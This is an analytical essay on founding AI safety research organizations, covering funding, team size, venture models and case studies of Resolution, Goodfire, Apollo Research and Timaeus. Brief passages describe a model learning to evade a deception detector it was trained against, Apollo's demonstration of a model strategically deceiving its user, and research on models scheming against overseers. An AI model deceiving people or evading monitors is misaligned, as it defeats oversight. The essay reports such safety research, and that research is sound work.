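1. Is the agenda different from what existing organizations do? The people working on the nearest thing to it are the best judges. If one of them would gladly take it on, joining them is probably better. If they think it is a bad idea, the founder should understand why before hiring anyone.
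2. Would an employer let them build a team? A vague promise of leadership later on is not enough. They need to know how many people they could hire in the first year, who would choose the questions and who would control the budget. If money is the only obstacle, a funder may pay for the team.
3. Who would do the work otherwise? This applies to both options. Another group may be about to start something similar, and another candidate may be able to do the job almost as well.
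4. What would failure cost? The bill includes the founder's time, the savings they can afford to lose, and whatever the co-founder and staff would have done elsewhere. Hobbhahn suggested that two to five people first work together for half a year and disband without hard feelings if it goes badly, which is much cheaper than closing an organization with employees and an office.

### A worked comparison

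Suppose a research lead has a job offer from an organization of 40 people and is also considering founding a new one with a friend. The comparison covers three years and counts researcher-years that wouldn't happen otherwise, where a researcher-year is one competent researcher's work for a year. All the inputs are invented.

In the job, she leads two people who would otherwise work outside AI safety. Together, the three of them contribute nine researcher-years, minus one for hiring and settling in, which leaves eight. If she turned the job down, the employer's next choice would get half as much done, so her joining adds four researcher-years.

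The new organization has four researchers, including both founders. Setting up takes half of their first year, so they complete two researcher-years of work in that year. If the funder renews their grant, they complete four in each of the next two years, for a total of ten. Her co-founder would otherwise have spent the three years on equally useful safety research elsewhere, so success adds seven researcher-years to what would have been done anyway.

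If the funder declines to renew, the organization closes after a year and both founders spend six months finding jobs. The organization adds two researcher-years, but the co-founder has lost one and a half, leaving a net gain of half a researcher-year. She then spends the remaining eighteen months in a job like the one she turned down, which adds two more, so failure adds 2.5 in total. With a 40% chance of renewal, founding adds 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 4.3 researcher-years, slightly more than joining.

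The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column gives the chance of renewal above which founding is better.

| Assumption changed | Joining adds | Founding adds | Renewal chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4.3 | 33% |
| The employer would otherwise leave the job empty | 8 | 5.5 | Joining always wins |
| The employer gives her no team | 1.5 | 3.6 | 4% |
| Other groups would have done half of the new organization's research | 4 | 1.7 | Joining always wins |

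The chance of renewal decides the matter only when the two options are otherwise close. The answer is most sensitive to how good the employer's next choice is. She should take the job if that person would get less than about 45% as much done as she would, and found an organization otherwise. Managers who are hard to replace should therefore usually join an existing organization. A research lead has more reason to found one if the employer has several other good candidates. The row with the empty job also roughly applies to someone who uses a funder's money to start a new team inside an existing organization, because the team wouldn't exist without her.

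The example treats every researcher-year as equally valuable, which founders rarely believe. If her own agenda were worth twice as much as the employer's, founding would add the equivalent of 9.5 researcher-years and beat even the job that nobody else could fill. But 80,000 Hours warns that estimates of a project's cost-effectiveness typically become less impressive when done more carefully. She would benefit from asking people with no stake in the project how good the agenda is.

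## The case for founding one large organization

A founder can avoid some of the weaknesses of a five-person organization by starting a much bigger one. The clearest example is Resolution, a Berkeley nonprofit that secured a $160 million commitment within a month of its launch. Its researchers study how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

### How Resolution began

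Three of Resolution's seven founders came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Geoffrey Irving was its chief scientist and had earlier worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau were on its alignment team. The other four, Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, came from Timaeus, which grew out of one of the two ideas that Hobbhahn had wanted to support in 2023. Irving, Holness-Tofts and colleagues announced the organization on June 10, 2026, in *Sequent*, which was also the organization's original name. Two weeks later, Irving renamed it Resolution because a friend's startup had launched as Sequent about a month before.

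At launch, Resolution planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It aimed to raise $100–150 million at first, and at least ten times as much later if the early work went well. Its first grant, described in the July post *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, includes $108 million in firm funding. The other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the researchers need. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation.

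Coefficient Giving, in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), confirmed the amount and called the grant its largest ever for AI safety. In all of 2024, it had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) put the grant at about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it started as a nonprofit.

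Resolution pays well above nonprofit and academic rates, but salaries needn't use up the grant. Sixty people at an assumed $400,000 each, including benefits and office space, would cost $24 million a year, or $72 million over three years. That would leave $36 million of the unconditional part of the grant for computing and other expenses, or $88 million if Coefficient also pays the conditional part.

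### Why start so large?

The founders don't know which approach to alignment will work, so they plan to pursue several at once. They also think these approaches can fill one another's gaps, and that researchers will notice the gaps sooner if they work together.

Their main example combines the work of the two founding teams. Timaeus used singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how training shapes what a neural network learns. This might show researchers when to intervene in training, but not what behavior to aim for. The AISI team worked on *scalable oversight*, using AI to help supervise AI that people can't reliably check by themselves. In one version, called debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. Even if honesty is the best strategy in theory, debate is useless if training never leads the models to adopt that strategy. Learning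 theory might help researchers predict whether training will make the models honest.

Irving's best guess is that superintelligence will arrive in two to three years. Organizations that exchanged ideas every six months would do so only four to six times before then. This is a good argument for close contact but a weaker one for a single employer. The AISI team and Timaeus found their example while they were separate, and groups can share an office without merging. Some of Resolution's researchers work remotely from London and Melbourne.

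Security is a better reason to start large. AI companies now keep some of their best models from wide release for long periods, and they may not share them with outsiders whose security is poor. If adequate security costs $2 million a year, that is about $33,000 per person for an organization of 60, but $400,000 per person for an organization of five. The $2 million is also nearly twice the illustrative first-year budget for a team of five. Spending the money doesn't guarantee access, though, because a company can still refuse, or may not be the only party that decides.

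The founders also expected one large organization to raise money more easily than several small ones. They need a lot because they want to automate much of their research, which requires engineers and heavy paid use of AI models. Irving told 80,000 Hours that theory may be easier to automate than experimental work because proofs can make it clear whether an attempt has succeeded. The grant suggests the founders were right about raising money, although Irving's reputation presumably helped. Small projects can also get money quickly. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation.

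The founders admit that automation may not work in time, because models make mistakes that are hard to catch when the work depends on judgment. AI companies are also trying automation, so Resolution's emphasis on theory is more distinctive than its use of automation. Anthropic, for example, tested AI agents on finding ways to correct alignment failures, and the agents' best method for one failure, deception, beat ideas from experienced researchers.

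Spreading the money over several approaches helps most if they don't all fail for the same reason. If six approaches each had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that a shared problem, such as unreliable automation, ruins all six, and that each has an independent 20% chance otherwise. Each approach still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 37%. Six separate organizations would share some problems, since they would use the same AI models, but they wouldn't all depend on one chief scientist and one grant.

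At UK AISI, Irving's team had already tried spreading money more widely through the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. Total support for the fund had reached £27 million when UK AISI announced the first 60 grantees. Irving described that work as a bet on building the field and Resolution as a shift toward machines.

### Keeping the advantages of small teams

Resolution has a federated structure. A handful of research directors report to Irving, and each runs an area with substantial freedom over its questions, culture and hiring. The founders hope this will preserve what they like about small alignment teams, including their focus, opinionated leaders and the little time they spend on coordination.

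Early on, five researchers joined Resolution to work on agent foundations, the attempt to build a mathematical theory of how minds reason and make decisions. Jeremy Gillen wrote in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that most AI safety research, including his own team's, seemed unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence came soon, and that he thought delaying or stopping the race toward it was generally a higher priority. He had also worried that Resolution's work on automation might make AI more capable. His best guess was that Resolution would avoid this, but he didn't want his team's arrival to count as an endorsement of everything else it did.

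Few small organizations would hire a whole team with such doubts about their plans, so the directors' freedom seems real so far. But it is easier to grant while there is plenty of money. It will be harder to maintain when two directors want the same computing budget, or when Irving loses faith in one of the areas. He has said he wouldn't put everything into a single favorite area even if time were short, partly because extra computing brings diminishing returns and partly because researchers shouldn't have to fear sudden dismissal.

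### Why not join an AI company?

The founders would have had much better access to models inside an AI company. They stayed out because, in their words, "We might need to yell", and because they thought company researchers get drawn into too few kinds of project, most of them purely experimental.

Irving later said he had explained the second reason badly. He wants Resolution to publish the obstacles it finds throughout its work, alongside any successes, rather than treat yelling as a last resort. His example comes from debate experiments with human participants, run by Beth Barnes, who later founded METR. The debaters argued about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. But Irving had hired Barnes at OpenAI to do this work, so an AI company can evidently produce discouraging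 results. Independence matters more when someone then has to say publicly that a company should slow down.

In *Import AI 461*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark welcomed an organization independent enough to raise the alarm if a leading company did something dangerous. That independence has limits, because Resolution wants early access to the companies' models. It also hopes that AI safety will benefit from new donations by the OpenAI Foundation and from wealth created by Anthropic's stock market listing. If that money funds its work, Resolution will have more to lose by criticizing either company.

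The worry about uniformity has more support. When Irving left DeepMind in 2023, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do fit better inside an AI company. In *Reflections on AISI*, he called that view "a bad take", though he still thinks companies are the easiest place for work that needs full-scale training or complete access to the newest models' internals. He says companies do hardly any theory. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* also offers some support, since the company gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project and said it wanted to help conceptual work outside the leading labs.

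None of this requires a large organization, because a nonprofit with five staff can be just as independent of AI companies. Not all theorists want to work in one place, either. A group led by cryptographers set up its own nonprofit, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), to look for AI designs that researchers can analyze for safety before anyone deploys them.

### What became of Timaeus

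Timaeus, which began as a remote-first group, has merged into Resolution. According to Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*, Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.6 million for Timaeus in January 2025, roughly a hundredth of what Coefficient has now promised Resolution. A profile on the jobs site Simplify suggests that Resolution is legally Timaeus Research Inc. under a new name, which would have spared the founders a new application for charitable status. However, the profile gets the launch month wrong, so it is weak evidence.

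The merger complicates the choice between many small organizations and one large one. Small grants had given Timaeus's founders time to develop an agenda and show that they could lead research. Without Timaeus, Resolution would have started with little more than part of a government team. A funder creating another organization like Resolution would probably also have to look for its leaders in small groups.

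The merger also means that Resolution's growth overstates the field's growth. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported that Resolution had an office and nearly 30 staff by early August. That headcount is most of the way to the lower end of its two-year target, but many of the staff had already been working on alignment at Timaeus or AISI.

Resolution was then still looking for a chief operating officer or operational co-founder, who would help Irving divide money among the research areas and raise the next, much larger round of funding. AI safety organizations find this kind of manager the hardest to hire, and Resolution needs one sooner than a team of five would. Meanwhile, it has kept expanding, and in September its *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* advertised jobs in another area.

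### What it costs the rest of the field

The founders acknowledge that new organizations are short of experienced researchers to lead them, and that Resolution may make this worse by recruiting the same people. The rest of the field loses out when Resolution hires a research director who would otherwise have founded an organization, but a director who would have stayed in a team without enough money or engineers may get more done at Resolution.

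At launch, Resolution had no plans to hire people who still needed substantial mentoring, and its founders worried about how this would affect early-career researchers. They have since become a little more open to taking on such people. Gillen's team intends to take interns and junior researchers later, and MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)* lists the co-founder as a mentor. But Holness-Tofts wants some fellows with impressive experience outside AI safety, such as helping a startup grow, so this won't help every beginner.

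Concentrated funding is risky for Resolution as well as for its competitors. Coefficient is its only initial funder, so if Coefficient changed its mind, that would threaten all of Resolution's research areas at once. By contrast, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists several funders of another AI safety nonprofit's expansion, including Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences. Resolution's founders want to offset their advantage in raising money by recommending smaller organizations to funders, and the grant includes a small budget for Resolution to give away.

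The same $160 million would pay for 106 seed grants of $1.5 million, but there probably aren't 106 research leads ready to use them. Coefficient also says that staff time is the main limit on its grantmaking, and one large proposal takes far less time to investigate than 106 small ones. That time saving isn't evidence that a large organization does better research.

Ten organizations with $16 million each would be a more realistic alternative. They would have separate leaders and reputations, and one could close without endangering the others. But if each needed $2 million a year of security, as in the earlier example, it would spend $6 million over three years. That is more than a third of its money, compared with less than 4% of Resolution's grant for the same protection. The case for one large organization is therefore strongest if alignment theory needs unreleased models, while ten smaller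 ones look better if researchers can make good progress with models that anyone can buy.

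## The case for copying startup and biotech company-building

Investors in startups and biotech have decades of practice creating small organizations, many of which they expect to fail. Their methods differ mainly in how much of the organization exists before the investor gets involved.

### Starting with a team

Y Combinator (YC), the best-known startup accelerator, usually chooses founders who already have a team and an idea. They spend about three months building their product with advice from YC's partners, then pitch to investors at a demo day.

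Y Combinator (YC) gives every company the same $500,000, with no milestones to meet. Nathoo explains in *The Y Combinator Deal* that $125,000 of it buys a fixed 7% of the company, while the share bought by the other $375,000 depends on the terms later investors get. If they value the company at $15 million, the $375,000 becomes 2.5%, and YC has 9.5% in total.

YC companies have fairly high survival rates. According to Rocketlist's *YC mortality table* (2026), 17.6% of the 2021 batch and 33.9% of the 2016 batch are now inactive. Lenny's Newsletter gives a rougher figure of 13% for all YC companies, but many of those are too young to have failed. For comparison, Carta's *The Startup Class of 2018* followed 3,067 American startups and counted 49% as closed after about six years. Carta's closures include some companies that were still operating but had never raised a full investment round, so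 the real gap is smaller. YC also picks its companies from a huge number of applicants, and survival rates don't show how much of the difference is due to the program rather than to that selection.

A small standard deal would save AI safety funders from negotiating every grant, but the amount YC invests is a worse fit. Hobbhahn's proposed starter package for a team of five would come to between $500,000 and $1.5 million, so YC's whole investment would cover the first year only if costs were at the bottom of that range. A safety nonprofit also has only a few large funders to ask, while a YC company can pitch to hundreds of investors at the end of the program.

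### Starting with individuals

Entrepreneurs First (formerly Entrepreneur First) is closer to an incubator. It accepts people who have no co-founder and sometimes no idea. Its program has had two stages, Form and Launch. During the 12-week Form stage, participants work full-time on finding a co-founder and something to build. The firm currently offers them a living grant while they look, without taking shares in return, then up to $250,000 once they form a company and up to $5 million in later rounds.

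Entrepreneur First says that 80% of participants find a co-founder within eight weeks. This is a weak measure of success, since a pair can still split up or fail to get investment. In *Entrepreneur First London*, gregario (2019) recalled that staff began by telling his cohort that most of them wouldn't reach the end.

This resembles the trial period that Hobbhahn advised, except that the program supplies the partners and sets a deadline. It could help a capable researcher who doesn't know a suitable partner, but it would do less for someone without a good agenda, because a research agenda can't be tested as quickly and clearly as a startup idea. A startup can show its idea to customers within weeks, and Entrepreneurs First expects its best companies to have hundreds of thousands in revenue by demo day.

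### Starting with a hypothesis

Flagship Pioneering, the firm that launched the vaccine maker Moderna, doesn't wait for founders. Flagship Pioneering's *Process* describes four stages:

1. **Exploration.** Staff scientists ask a far-fetched "what if" question, and outside experts look for weaknesses in the answer. Flagship does 80 to 100 of these a year.
2. **ProtoCo.** A promising exploration becomes a prototype company. A founding team tests the science in the laboratory and closes the project if it doesn't work. Flagship starts eight to ten a year.
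3. **NewCo.** If the science holds up, Flagship commits serious money, and the company recruits a board, a chief executive and other managers. Flagship forms six to eight a year.
4. **GrowthCo.** The company becomes independent and raises money from outside investors. Twenty-five have listed on the stock market since 2013.

If these numbers are typical, about nine in ten ideas fail at the first stage, but only about a quarter of the prototype companies fail at the second. Flagship therefore saves most of its money by rejecting ideas before building anything around them.

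Flagship's process also makes projects easier to reject. In STVP's *A Process for Innovation* (2024), a speaker from Flagship explains that a project has only a number until it becomes a NewCo, because the staff don't want to fall in love with it. An AI safety founder usually has a name, a website and a mission statement before the first experiment. If Gooen is right that nonprofits close too late, this kind of attachment may be part of the reason. Flagship's scientists can also drop a project more easily because they have another exploration to move on to.

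Third Rock Ventures works in a similar way. Fortune's *Third Rock Ventures giving birth to a new generation of biotechs* (2015) describes how the firm created Foundation Medicine, a cancer-testing company. The firm had the idea in 2008, designed the service, wrote the business plan, put in $25 million and picked the chief executive. In 2015, the drug company Roche agreed to buy a $1 billion stake. Third Rock Ventures' *Company Creation Strategy* says the firm spends an unusually long time testing an idea before launch and fills management jobs with its own people until it can recruit permanent staff.

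Investment rises steeply once a company launches. Third Rock put $45 million into Revolution Medicines in 2015, according to the University of Illinois Research Park's *Third Rock Ventures Invests $45 Million in Revolution Medicines* (2015), and BioWorld reported that Flagship committed $50 million to Laronde in 2021. Third Rock has launched more than 70 companies, which have brought 27 products to market. The product count doesn't give a survival rate, because it includes only successes and one company can have several products.

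### Active grantmaking

Coefficient Giving already does something similar when it makes active grants. Once its staff have defined a project, they look for a suitable founder, try to persuade that person to take the money, and adapt the plan to the founder's strengths and views.

At the end of 2025, Coefficient was hiring recruiters to do much more active grantmaking. It said that it received no promising applications for most of the work it wanted to fund, including software to protect AI models from theft, tools to detect dangerous AI behavior in the wild, and ways to verify that countries are keeping an AI treaty. Coefficient's staff thought their earlier active grants had been very successful, though they were judging their own work. They also said that active grantmaking took far more of their time than investigating applications.

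| Model | What exists at the start | Who chooses the idea | Who leads | First money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator | A team, usually with an idea | The founders | The founders | $500,000 |
| Entrepreneur First | Individuals | The founders, after pairing up | The founders | A living grant, then up to $250,000 |
| Flagship Pioneering | A scientific question | The firm's scientists | Staff, then recruited managers | Internal research money, then millions at launch |
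| Active grantmaking | A gap the funder has noticed | The funder, with changes by the founder | A founder the funder recruits | A grant that fits the project |

Active grantmaking leaves out Flagship's second stage. The funder goes straight from an idea to a search for a founder, who learns whether the idea works only after leaving a job to pursue it. Coefficient could fund a short test first, as pre-seed grants sometimes do, but it has no laboratory where its own staff could test many ideas and drop most of them.

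### How far the comparison with biotech goes

Biotech and AI safety both depend on research that may not work, and in both fields the person with the best idea is often a poor choice to run an organization. Venture creation divides the work, so a research lead who dreads payroll and fundraising could supply an agenda and direct the science while someone else manages the organization.

The comparison is weakest on how to measure success. Before a trial begins, a drug company chooses a clinical endpoint, such as how many patients are alive after two years, and a regulator reviews the result. A safety organization can publish good papers for five years without anyone knowing whether it has made a catastrophe less likely.

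An invented example shows how much a decisive test matters. A funder has ten research agendas, two of which are worth pursuing. Testing each one costs $50,000, and every agenda that passes gets a $1.5 million seed grant. A decisive test passes 90% of the good agendas and 10% of the bad ones. A vague test, such as a panel's opinion of a pilot study, passes 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones.

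| Test | Good agendas funded | Bad agendas funded | Total cost | Cost per good agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fund all ten) | 2.0 | 8.0 | $15.0 million | $7.5 million |
| Vague | 1.2 | 3.2 | $7.1 million | $5.9 million |
| Decisive | 1.8 | 0.8 | $4.4 million | $2.4 million |

Even the vague test saves money, but it rejects 40% of the good agendas, and nearly three quarters of the agendas it passes are bad. Most of the benefit comes from a test that can reliably distinguish good agendas from bad ones.

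Some safety projects have a clear test of success. Engineers can check whether security software stops a simulated theft, or whether a monitor catches sabotage that researchers planted. Several of the gaps on Coefficient's list call for work that can be tested this way, and venture creation looks promising for them. It is a poor fit for alignment theory, where experienced researchers disagree about whether whole approaches make sense.

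An investor can sell shares in one very successful company and use the proceeds to pay for many failures. A charity has no shares to sell, so a donor who funds ten nonprofits gets no money back, even if all ten do excellent work, and has to find new money for the next ten.

People may be harder to find than money. Third Rock had a team of 50 scientists and technologists in 2015, more than most AI safety organizations employ. A safety version would need experienced researchers to develop ideas in-house, and other organizations want the same small group as research leads. Hiring a few of them could still be worthwhile if each could test several agendas a year. AI safety organizations also struggle to fill senior management jobs, while biotech firms can hire executives who have run drug companies before.

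### What a SAFE is

Founders who expect to have customers can use the investors' methods directly by starting a company. Their first money often comes through a SAFE, a simple agreement for future equity. Y Combinator's *The SAFE* describes it as a short contract in which an investor pays now for shares that the company will issue later, when it raises a *priced round*, an investment at an agreed price per share. YC's Carolynn Levy created it in 2013. With a SAFE, the two sides don't have to decide exactly what the company is worth at such an early stage. Usually they negotiate only a *valuation cap*, the highest valuation at which the investor's money can convert into shares.

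The *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund* (SAIF) invests $100,000 with a cap of $10 million. Its founder, Geoff Ralston, was president of YC from 2019 to 2022, and he gives each company weekly advice. Granted AI, a grants directory, says that the cap is *post-money*, so the $10 million includes what SAFE investors have put in. If the company reaches or passes that valuation, the fund's stake is:

$100,000 ÷ $10,000,000 = 1%

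This is SAIF's stake just before the new investors' money comes in. If they then buy 20% of the company, SAIF's share falls to 0.8%. If the priced round values the company at only $5 million before the new money, the SAFE converts at that lower value and SAIF gets about 2% instead.

These terms are generous to founders. At the same rate, they would give up 5% of the company for $500,000, compared with 9.5% in the YC example. But $100,000 would cover only a little over a month of the illustrative first-year budget, so the founders would soon need other investors. SAIF aims to help founders reach those investors, and McKay reports in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* that this help includes coaching for YC applications.

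Even an investor who cares about safety needs some companies to become very large. Granted AI says that SAIF has backed more than 25 companies. At $100,000 each, 25 companies would cost $2.5 million. Suppose one of them reached a valuation of $1.25 billion and later rounds had halved SAIF's 1% stake. The remaining stake would be worth $6.25 million on paper, enough to cover all 25 investments twice over. A company won't grow that large by selling a tool that only 30 research groups want to buy, even if the tool is useful.

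In *Accelerating Safely*, Ralston writes that whether to accelerate AI is no longer the question. Founders who think it is the main question, as some alignment researchers do, would probably do better to seek funding elsewhere.

### Goodfire

Goodfire has gone furthest as an investor-funded safety research company. Eric Ho, Daniel Balsam and Tom McGrath founded the company, a public benefit corporation, in 2024 to work on interpretability. It raised $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million in February 2026. Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation to Design Models* (2026) lists mostly ordinary venture firms as investors in the later round, along with Juniper Ventures, which specializes in companies that try to make AI safe. The two rounds total $200 million, more than Coefficient's record grant to Resolution.

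Some of this money pays for work with little direct connection to preventing serious harm from AI. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* describes how Goodfire, working with the Mayo Clinic, used a genetics model's internal computations to make predictions about 4.2 million gene variants. Goodfire considers this kind of science a core part of its mission. Customers in medicine may also pay for interpretability methods that safety researchers can use.

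The work that worries safety researchers is closer to AI development. In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath proposed using interpretability during training to control what a model learns from each example. For instance, a model trained on arithmetic written in pirate slang could learn the arithmetic without the slang.

Many safety researchers want to keep interpretability out of training so that it can serve as an independent check. Suppose a tool detects deception inside a model, and developers train the model until the tool stops finding any. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive in a way the tool can't detect. Commenters on *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* argued that training pressure would move into the parts of the model nobody understands.

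McGrath acknowledged the problem and suggested using some interpretability methods for training and others for testing. He also described an experiment on reducing hallucinations, which are false statements made up by a model. A *probe*, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity, examined a frozen copy of the model and supplied the reward for training. Hallucinations fell, and the probe could still detect them in the trained model. This is encouraging, but hallucinating differs from deliberately hiding something. McGrath said that ways of preserving the independent check were hypothetical and needed extensive testing before being used on a leading model.

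### Do investors pull research toward what sells?

The objection to the company form is that Goodfire's investors need large profits, and the companies building the most advanced AI are the obvious source. Goodfire might then sell training methods before anyone knew whether the methods ruined the independent check.

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a Google DeepMind interpretability researcher defended the research, pointing out that DeepMind's own staff, fellows at Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI had all studied the same thing. Goodfire's interest in it is therefore poor evidence that investors distorted the company's agenda. A commenter replied that the complaint was about selling the methods, and that AI companies tend to adopt a useful technique unless someone has already proved it harmful.

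The two sides also disagreed about whether there was anything to sell. One critic couldn't see where investors expected more than $1.2 billion in profits to come from, other than training the most advanced models. The DeepMind researcher thought this would be a bad business because it had about five possible customers, and none was likely to pay more than $25 million for methods it could rediscover itself. To the researcher, companies that adapt open models seemed a better market. McGrath also thought leading AI companies were highly unlikely to be among Goodfire's main customers, but he wouldn't rule them out, partly because Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools.

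By November 2026, the critics' prediction looked more plausible. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Goodfire would be one of four outside organizations to place researchers inside the company.

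Goodfire's role differs from that of the other three. OpenAI describes the work as monitoring, debugging and aligning training runs, mainly for the benefit of its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, but he was glad OpenAI was getting the help. Apollo Research, by contrast, will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. The nonprofit Transluce also says, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that its assessment is meant to inform both OpenAI and the public.

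Goodfire's case shows that a company can move toward working with the biggest AI developers within a year of its chief scientist calling that unlikely. It doesn't show that Goodfire has made AI more dangerous. Helping OpenAI find out what goes wrong in training could be among the most useful things an interpretability group does, and a nonprofit might have accepted the same job.

The best evidence on the other side is that Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI's interest because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. An offer of $5 billion would have been four times its February valuation, so its investors evidently didn't force a quick sale, though they may have expected the company to be worth more later. Goodfire has also kept doing research in public. In September 2026, Ai2, a nonprofit that releases fully open models, described how Goodfire had used those models to trace unwanted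 behavior to individual training examples and test fixes.

Smaller companies face the same pressure with less money to resist it. Seldon Lab wrote in its Manifund funding application that some of its startups might drift away from safety-critical problems despite its guidance. If that happened, it expected them to be competent teams building security-related tools with less impact.

Staff at a nonprofit that gets most of its money from one large funder may also choose projects to please that funder. But a philanthropic funder can decide to pay for an unwelcome finding or a theory with no customers, whereas most investors need a return. A company is therefore a reasonable choice for a security product that buyers can test themselves, but a riskier one for an organization whose main job is to tell the public that its customers' models are unsafe.

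Founders who choose a company anyway have the most freedom to set limits before the first priced round. A SAFE normally gives investors no vote until it converts, so until then the founders can usually decide by themselves which customers to refuse and what the company will always be free to publish.

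## How research organizations founded since 2021 started

Founders usually announce a new organization once they have a team, a plan and some money. Their announcements and later progress reports show what they had at the start and what they added afterward. Some organizations began with published results and enough money for a few months, while others, mostly since 2025, began with tens of millions of dollars and little finished work.

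### Apollo Research

Apollo Research opened in London in May 2023 to study whether AI models deceive the people overseeing them. In *Announcing Apollo Research*, Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues (2023) listed eight starting members, although one had already left for another opportunity and another wouldn't arrive for a few months. They knew this was an unusually large team for a new organization, but expected it to work because many of them had worked together before and all agreed on a fairly concrete agenda, which combined tests of models' behavior with interpretability.

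METR, then called ARC Evals, was already testing models for dangerous abilities. Apollo's founders planned to study deception in more depth, but they thought a second team would be worth having even if it did the same work, because its mistakes would be partly independent of the first team's.

Apollo Research had enough money to start but was $1.4 million short for the first year, and its founders didn't intend to hire until they had closed the gap. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) records a startup grant of $1,535,480 in June, slightly more than the shortfall. Five days after the launch, the founders raised their estimate of how much extra money they could use from $4–6 million to $7–10 million.

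Five months after launch, Apollo presented its first prominent result at the UK government's AI Safety Summit, demonstrating that a language model under pressure can strategically deceive its user. Apollo's interpretability papers took longer, partly because it kept that work private for its first six months. By its first anniversary, Apollo had grown from seven to 15 full-time staff in about eight months (Apollo Research, 2024). It had received support from seven funders and had two commercial contracts.

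Apollo took much longer to settle on a legal form. Rethink Priorities, a research charity, was its fiscal sponsor, and the founders planned to leave after six to twelve months but stayed for almost 32. They had said from the beginning that they might start a company, but that they preferred philanthropic or public funding because profits could pull them away from safety. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation because it expected demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply. The venture firm 50Y led the company's seed round, and the company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer.

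To protect its mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put that mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has advised Apollo since 2024, was the first to hold the seat. The other two directors can outvote him, so he can object to a decision but can't block it alone. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), the company now has a product, Watcher, that monitors AI coding agents and can block their actions. Its researchers have moved from mainly testing current models to studying whether future ones will scheme, meaning secretly work against their overseers.

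### Timaeus

Timaeus started with much less money. Its founders began planning in June 2023 and announced it that October with a $142,000 grant from Manifund donors, which would have paid for the illustrative five-person organization for less than two months. At the time, Timaeus had four core members and was about to add two research assistants. A charity called Ashgro was its fiscal sponsor.

Daniel Murfet, the research director, was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. Jesse Hoogland had co-founded a health technology startup and then been a MATS fellow, Stan van Wingerden had been chief technology officer of a trading firm, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was a doctoral student. Murfet kept his university post at first, and many of the group's collaborators were doctoral students or academics. The university presumably paid for much of the work, which helps explain how such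 a small grant could support an organization.

Before launching Timaeus, the founders had also released a software package, held a conference in Berkeley, and mostly or entirely finished two of their first papers. The biggest uncertainty was their scientific bet that important structures inside a neural network form at distinct points in training, and that researchers could learn to detect these points. Four months after the launch, Timaeus reported finding such stages in two small models. Some of the changes were gradual, so the team stopped describing them all as sudden transitions, but it had enough evidence to continue.

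Timaeus raised money more slowly than its founders had hoped. They had planned to raise $1–5 million in the second quarter of 2024, but by the middle of that year they had raised $800,000 since launch. That would last until January, and they were paying well below the usual rates for AI safety research. They then asked for another $670,000. *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* received $80,680, 12% of that amount. Other funders, including UK AISI and Coefficient Giving, supplied the rest of the runway. In early 2025, Timaeus had eight staff and about $2.5 million for the year.

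Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and was informally advising Timaeus, was one of its donors in 2024. He was impressed by the team and its output, but said he hadn't evaluated the research in depth and was somewhat skeptical of this kind of theory. He expected the founders to notice if they reached a dead end and switch to something better, so he was backing their judgment more than their agenda. A funder who didn't know the founders would have found it much harder to rely on their judgment.

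Hoogland's connections probably helped with the first grant too. Two of the main donors were Ryan Kidd of MATS and Evan Hubinger, who had supervised him there.

Timaeus merged into Resolution in 2026. By then, Murfet had given up a tenured job for this research, as Resolution notes. Resolution's first grant is more than 1,100 times as large as the one that launched Timaeus.

### Transluce

Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann had established research careers when they founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems and launched in October 2024. Steinhardt ran an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, and had earlier been at OpenAI, according to LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt*. Schwettmann, a research scientist at MIT, had already founded two nonprofits. The founding team also included Neil Chowdhury, who, according to MATS, worked on safety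 at OpenAI.

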